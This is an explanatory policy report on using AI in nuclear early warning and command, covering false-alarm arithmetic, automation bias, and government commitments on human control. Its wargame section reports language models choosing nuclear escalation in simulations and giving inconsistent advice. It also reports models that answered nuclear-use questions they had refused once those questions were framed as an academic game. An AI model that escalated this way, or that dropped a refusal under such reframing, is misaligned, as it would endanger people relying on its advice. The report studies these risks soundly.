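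P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09

In a billion days there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only 9% of the alarms would be real. The assumptions are also optimistic, since they allow only one false alarm in about 274 years. NORAD had further serious false alarms in June 1980, seven months after the training scenario, when a faulty computer chip generated reports of incoming missiles.

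The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 50% |
| Two sensors with independent errors must agree | More than 99.9% |
| Two sensors must agree, but a tenth of false alarms affect both | 49% |
| One sensor, on a day when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

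Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, while improving detection makes almost none. So the commissioners had good reason to want AI to check sensor readings, provided it does remove errors. A second sensor helps even more, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. If one AI program interprets the data from both the satellites and the radars, a flaw in that program could make both appear to confirm an attack that is not happening, and most of the benefit of having two sensors would be lost.

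The last row matters in a crisis, when leaders may already think war is likely. That belief gives them good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but it may be wrong. Petrov was on duty in 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. An officer convinced that the Americans were about to attack might have looked at the same screen and concluded that the alarm was real.

### Why AI could make errors worse

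AI systems usually learn from many examples, but there are none of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Lowther and McGiffin contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go through repeated practice. Satellites have observed many test launches and space rockets, so engineers have real data on what a launch looks like, but they have none on how a launch that begins a nuclear war differs from one that does not. Engineers could train a program on simulated attacks, but the program would then learn their assumptions about how a war would start.

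People also tend to trust automated systems too much and to miss problems those systems do not flag, which researchers call automation bias. Keating gives the example of Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to *+972 Magazine*, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time.

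Keating also thinks automation bias may explain an incident earlier in 2026, when the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst who had used AI to prepare an intelligence report had wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story comes from CNN, which had four anonymous sources. Military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake, and one source believed it "almost started a war". But CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI, so it is too early to say this was clearly automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their information came from. She thought AI made it easier for them to be confident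 and harder for them to see the source.

Automation bias could be a particular problem in early warning because operators of a reliable system get little practice at doubting it. Petrov was suspicious partly because his system was new. An officer whose system had been right for 20 years would find it harder to reject an alarm, even though the base-rate example suggests the alarm would probably be false.

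AI that interprets signals in seconds could give leaders more time to think, but military planners could also use the saved time to launch sooner. If one country shortens its response time, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, leaving no country with more time to deliberate.

Finally, somebody could feed the system false information. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. A hacker might alter the data used to train a program or imitate the signals of an attack. False data can also enter the system by accident, as it did in 1979. Ordinary software has this weakness too, but engineers can usually trace how it reached a result, and tracing this is often much harder with a large AI model.

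### The case for allowing some AI

Excluding AI often means relying on old software and a tired officer, rather than the careful officer with whom supporters of exclusion compare AI. The United States is replacing its Cold War-era NC3 equipment, and the new equipment will need some kind of software. If AI could identify a launch a minute earlier, or recognise that an apparent launch was reflected sunlight, the president would have more time or better information. In the illustrative example, a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to 50%. AI that monitors a communications network for intruders might also prevent some of the tampering that critics fear.

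A ban would also need to define what it covers. Ord and colleagues objected to automation as well as AI, but some automation has been in NC3 for 60 years, and nobody proposes going back to telephones and paper maps. No sharp line separates a simple program that filters noise from a radar signal, a statistical model that classifies the signal, and a neural network that classifies it better. Governments could, for instance, exclude any program that learns its rules from data, but engineers would then have to leave out some useful tools that are less risky than the older software they would replace.

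These arguments are strongest for sensing and for protecting networks, where engineers can test a program against real launches or realistic cyber attacks. They are much weaker for using AI to give advice, where nobody knows the right answer. A claim that AI would reduce false alarms also needs evidence from independent tests. Military secrecy makes this evidence hard to get, because outsiders are unlikely to see the error rates.

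### How language models behave in nuclear wargames

Researchers have quite extensively tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on nuclear decisions. These models could plausibly draft options or summarise intelligence for leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated simulated conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer studies are larger or more elaborate.

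Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

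Payne counted that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model chose any of them. When one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war.

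GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. A defence ministry that tested it only without deadlines could have concluded it was very cautious. Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

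The game's rules probably account for some of the aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, in proportion to how much further it went, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made a concession would usually fall behind. The 95% figure may also overstate nuclear use, because Payne counted every action above a certain level, and some of the higher levels were threats. He notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and AI companies have since released newer models.

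Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country involved and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 questions, then asked eight models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

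| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Format | 21 games of up to 40 turns | Single multiple-choice questions |
| Size | 329 turns | About 380,000 answers |
| Nuclear use | Tactical use in 95% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |
| Nuclear threats | Strategic threats in 76% of games | 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |
| Main weakness | Scoring that rewards escalation | No human answers for comparison |

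The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, so a 2% chance of nuclear use at every decision would lead to it in nearly half of the games. Opponents who respond to each other and a scoring system that rewards escalation could explain much of the rest.

Inconsistency may be as serious a fault in an adviser as aggression. The models in the larger study gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. A president who asked such a system for advice might get a different answer by asking again. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

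The wording and the country mattered too. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Differences between languages are harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models played the only side with nuclear weapons. The earlier rounds were identical, so only the language of the prompt differed. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, so a refusal is not a very strong safeguard.

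None of these experiments tested a military system or measured how an official would respond to the advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues oppose doing so. The studies are a good reason to keep current language models out of the advising task, or at least to test the exact system and wording that officials would use. They provide very little evidence about programs that classify satellite images or detect intruders on a network, which work differently and produce answers that engineers can check.

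### Whether the person deciding is in control

Suppose a president sees a message that an attack is under way, with 98% confidence, and has six minutes to decide how to respond. One AI program has combined the sensor readings and another has ranked the possible responses. The president can refuse to launch, so this arrangement meets the commission's main requirement. But the president cannot find out whether the 98% comes from several independent sensors or from one program's mistake.

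Petrov was in a better position, although he had far less authority. He could see how many missiles the system had reported, he knew its weaknesses, and he could compare its report with radar. If the software had shown him only a conclusion, he would have had much less reason to doubt it. Human control therefore depends on what the person can check as well as on who gives the order.

Officers and conventional software already select the evidence a president sees, and an officer can be as wrong as a program. But a president can ask an officer to explain a judgement, or ask a second officer who reached an opinion separately. A language model will also offer an explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

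The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Experts who advised the US commission had suggested automated "tripwires" that would block any escalatory move until a person approved it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Tripwires would help prevent an unauthorised launch, but not one that a president approved because of false evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for dangers of this kind, which could at least reveal where several warnings depend on the same program.

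A more specific rule would keep one complete warning channel, from sensor to president, free of AI. Governments could also let AI cast doubt on an alarm but never raise one by itself. These rules would provide much of the benefit the commissioners wanted while protecting the independence that made the sensors in the two-sensor example so reliable. They would slightly increase the chance of missing a real attack. A country whose submarines can retaliate later can accept that risk more easily than one that plans to launch its missiles before they are hit.

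Even the complete ban in *Future Proof* would not have covered the report on the Chinese ship, because the analyst was apparently doing ordinary intelligence work outside NC3. An error in such work could still affect a nuclear decision. If American forces had boarded the ship and fighting had followed, leaders in both countries would have had reason to think an attack much more likely than usual, and they might have believed a false alarm that they would have dismissed a week earlier.

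## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state appears to have promised to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a commitment that Ord and colleagues urged Britain to make in 2021. Several, including the United States, Britain, France and China, have made the narrower promise that people will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Almost all of these promises are political statements that a government could drop without anyone else's approval, and other countries have no way to check whether a government is keeping them.

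### The Western statements of 2022

In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in the country's strategic systems, so it left room for AI in those systems. A year earlier, *Future Proof* had recommended that the government rule this out.

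That summer Britain, France and the United States wrote a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States made almost the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October, saying it would always keep a human "in the loop".

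The word "informing" extends this promise to the steps that come before the decision, so people must take part in those too. If the three governments had mentioned only the decision, the promise would have allowed a program to detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, as long as a president or prime minister gave the order. But the wording still allows people to use AI in the earlier steps, and an officer who spent ten seconds approving a program's assessment would arguably count as involved. Each government also decides for itself which actions are critical.

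In February 2023 the United States repeated the nuclear promise in a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. That November it issued a revised version, supported by other countries, without the promise. The Nuclear Posture Review still contained it, so American policy had not necessarily changed, but other governments could no longer sign up to the promise through the declaration.

### The American commitments of 2024

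In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memo that prohibited officials from using AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The memo probably had more practical force than a statement at a conference because it was an instruction to officials, but any later president could replace it.

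The following month, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met for 90 minutes in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media reports that the two countries had never agreed on this before, and that China had resisted both a public declaration and nuclear arms talks in general.

The Lima wording covers much less than the Western statements, because it mentions only the decision. It may not even rule out an automated "dead hand" like the one Lowther and McGiffin suggested. A government that built such a system could claim that a human had made the decision by choosing the responses in advance.

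In December 2024 Congress made a related principle American policy. Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The act gives three examples: the functioning of weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". These mostly concern the last steps, transmitting and executing an order. The provision does not mention early warning or advice to the president, where a mistake by AI could persuade a president to launch.

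The provision is a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it. In April 2023, members of both parties had proposed a stronger measure, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. A spending ban would have been easier to enforce, because congressional committees and auditors already examine how the Pentagon uses its money.

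### The General Assembly resolution

The United Nations General Assembly first took up the subject in 2025. On 1 December it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, countries maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies.

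These demands cover all of NC3 but do not exclude AI from any part of it. The request for published policies may not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, because "nuclear-weapon states" normally means the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

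Several of those states had already endorsed human control. They objected to the resolution for other reasons, according to a summary of their explanations by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Britain, France and the United States said they could not support a text that did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored dangers from AI outside NC3, as well as differences in how countries manage their nuclear systems and how much they disclose about them.

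The three Western governments described the text accurately. The Assembly mentioned benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as checking that countries are getting rid of their weapons. It did not mention that AI might catch a false alarm. The governments' objection also shows that they want to keep the option of using AI in NC3, but not how much they plan to use it.

RSIS suggests another motive. Although the resolution is not legally binding, it could create expectations about how nuclear-armed states should behave, and they may have wanted to prevent that. A vote on the same day gives some support to this explanation for Britain and France. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and neither country opposed it or abstained. They seem to have been more worried about outside scrutiny of their nuclear forces than about international discussion of military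 AI.

The United States, by contrast, voted against both resolutions. It had supported a similar text on military AI in 2024, under President Biden. In 2025, Klare reports, its delegation warned that the broader resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The American vote on nuclear weapons may therefore have had as much to do with President Trump's opposition to international regulation of AI as with the details of early warning.

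The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. It is unclear what the Assembly has done about it since then. Under the broader resolution, countries were due to hold three days of informal talks in 2026, and UN officials were to summarise them for the same session.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that they might move towards more detailed talks on the Lima understanding. Chinese analysts expected the two leaders to focus on broader matters, such as ways to communicate about military AI in a crisis. The agreements announced that September were closer to the analysts' prediction.

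During Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

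None of these agreements mentions nuclear weapons, but the channel for incidents could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. If an AI agent in one country broke into a military network in the other, the other side could conclude that somebody was trying to disable its warning system. Officials could use the channel to explain, before that happened, that nobody had ordered the attack, though the other side might not believe them.

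The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and there are three rather different accounts of what they agreed about AI. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

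The Chinese account is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was what China wanted both countries to do, and it could apply to civilian as well as military AI. The account quotes no agreement on military AI.

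US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He later said this meant that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Neither government included the agreement in a written statement about the talks, and neither has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

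If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen agreement is broader than the Lima one because it also covers attacks with conventional weapons. But it is weaker on nuclear weapons, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not define a "major" operation. Neither government is known to have withdrawn from the Lima understanding, which remains the clearer promise.

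### How strong the promises are

The table compares the commitments by how much of NC3 each covers, whether it is legally binding, whether a later government could drop it, and whether anyone could verify it.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legally binding? | Could a later government drop it? | Could anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons | No | Yes, by changing its policy | No |
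| American, British and French joint paper, 2022 | Human involvement in informing and executing decisions | No | Yes, by changing its policy | No |
| Biden's national security memo, October 2024 | Launch procedures | On American officials | Yes, a president could replace it | Only from inside the government |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Weapons, genuine orders and human action in carrying them out | A law, but only a statement of policy | Only with Congress's agreement | Congress could investigate; other countries could not |
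| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of all NC3 | No | No nuclear-armed state voted for it | No; reporting is voluntary |
| Trump and Xi, as Bessent described it, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | No | Yes, and there is no published text | No |

The broadest commitments have the least support from nuclear-armed states. None of those states voted for Resolution 80/23, which covers all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States and China accepted the Lima wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any country except possibly the United States, joined neither the Western statement nor the Lima one.

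It would also be hard to notice if a government abandoned one of these promises. A country that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to give three months' notice and explain why, but a government can drop a political statement by leaving a sentence out of its next strategy, as the United States did with its declaration in 2023. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly attributed the joint wording of 2022 to Britain and France but did not mention the United States. This may have been a drafting choice, but the text does not show whether the American promise still stands.

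### Why verification is difficult

Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted large objects. Under New START, the American and Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, they could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. Between visits, the two countries could watch silos and submarines by satellite. These methods can't show whether a missile's command system uses AI, because the missile looks the same either way.

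To prove that its warning system contained no AI, a country would have to show a rival how the software worked, and the rival could then look for ways to deceive or disable the system. Even a full inspection could soon be out of date, because engineers could install a different program as soon as the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need to be sure they had seen every computer, including the backups a government keeps secret so that they will survive an attack.

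Human control is even harder to inspect than software because it depends on what people do under pressure. An inspector could confirm that an officer must press a button before a warning goes to the president, but not whether the officer would question the warning or approve it automatically. RSIS notes that governments have not yet settled how to define human control or what counts as oversight, so two countries could disagree about whether the same arrangement kept a promise.

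Verification would be somewhat easier for the launch itself. A country could show visitors that two people must turn keys or enter codes by hand to launch a missile, and that no computer can do it for them. This would make a fully automatic launch less likely. But the visitors would not learn whether AI had produced the warning that led to the launch order, and the country could have other missiles with different controls.

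Most of the proposed measures therefore try to build confidence without proof. The UN General Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to publish their doctrines and describe how they apply them. Outsiders could then compare these descriptions with budgets, contracts and military exercises, and ask about any contradictions. The national safety reviews proposed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative would not require a government to show its systems to anyone else. That makes the proposal more realistic, and a review could find dangerous faults, but rivals would have to trust the results.

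Better communication requires even less trust. The United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) have agreed since 1988 to notify each other before testing long-range missiles. Each side can check a notification against its own satellite and radar data, and an expected launch is less likely to cause alarm, whether a person or a program interprets the signals. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents could provide similar reassurance, although AI incidents are much harder to observe from outside than missile launches.

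These measures would mostly reduce the damage from mistakes. They would do less about a government that secretly built an automatic launch system, though a government that wanted to deter an attack would have reason to reveal it. Governments are more likely to erode human control gradually, without breaking their published promises. Officials might add AI to one part of the warning system after another, each time with a person nominally in charge, until nobody could assess an attack without it.

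### The distance from exclusion

In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues asked for a limit on the technology, whereas governments have promised to keep a role for people. The two approaches overlap only at the final decision, which would require a human order under either. For sensing, assessing and advising, even the strongest promises let governments use any AI they choose, as long as humans are also involved. None of the texts includes *Future Proof*'s other proposal, that countries renounce cyber operations against one another's NC3.

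Governments have therefore moved much closer to the American AI commission's recommendation than to Ord and colleagues' proposal. Britain is the clearest example. It promised to keep political control of its nuclear weapons, but did not promise to exclude AI. In 2025 it voted against a resolution that would have allowed AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications under human oversight, partly because the text did not acknowledge how AI might improve the system.
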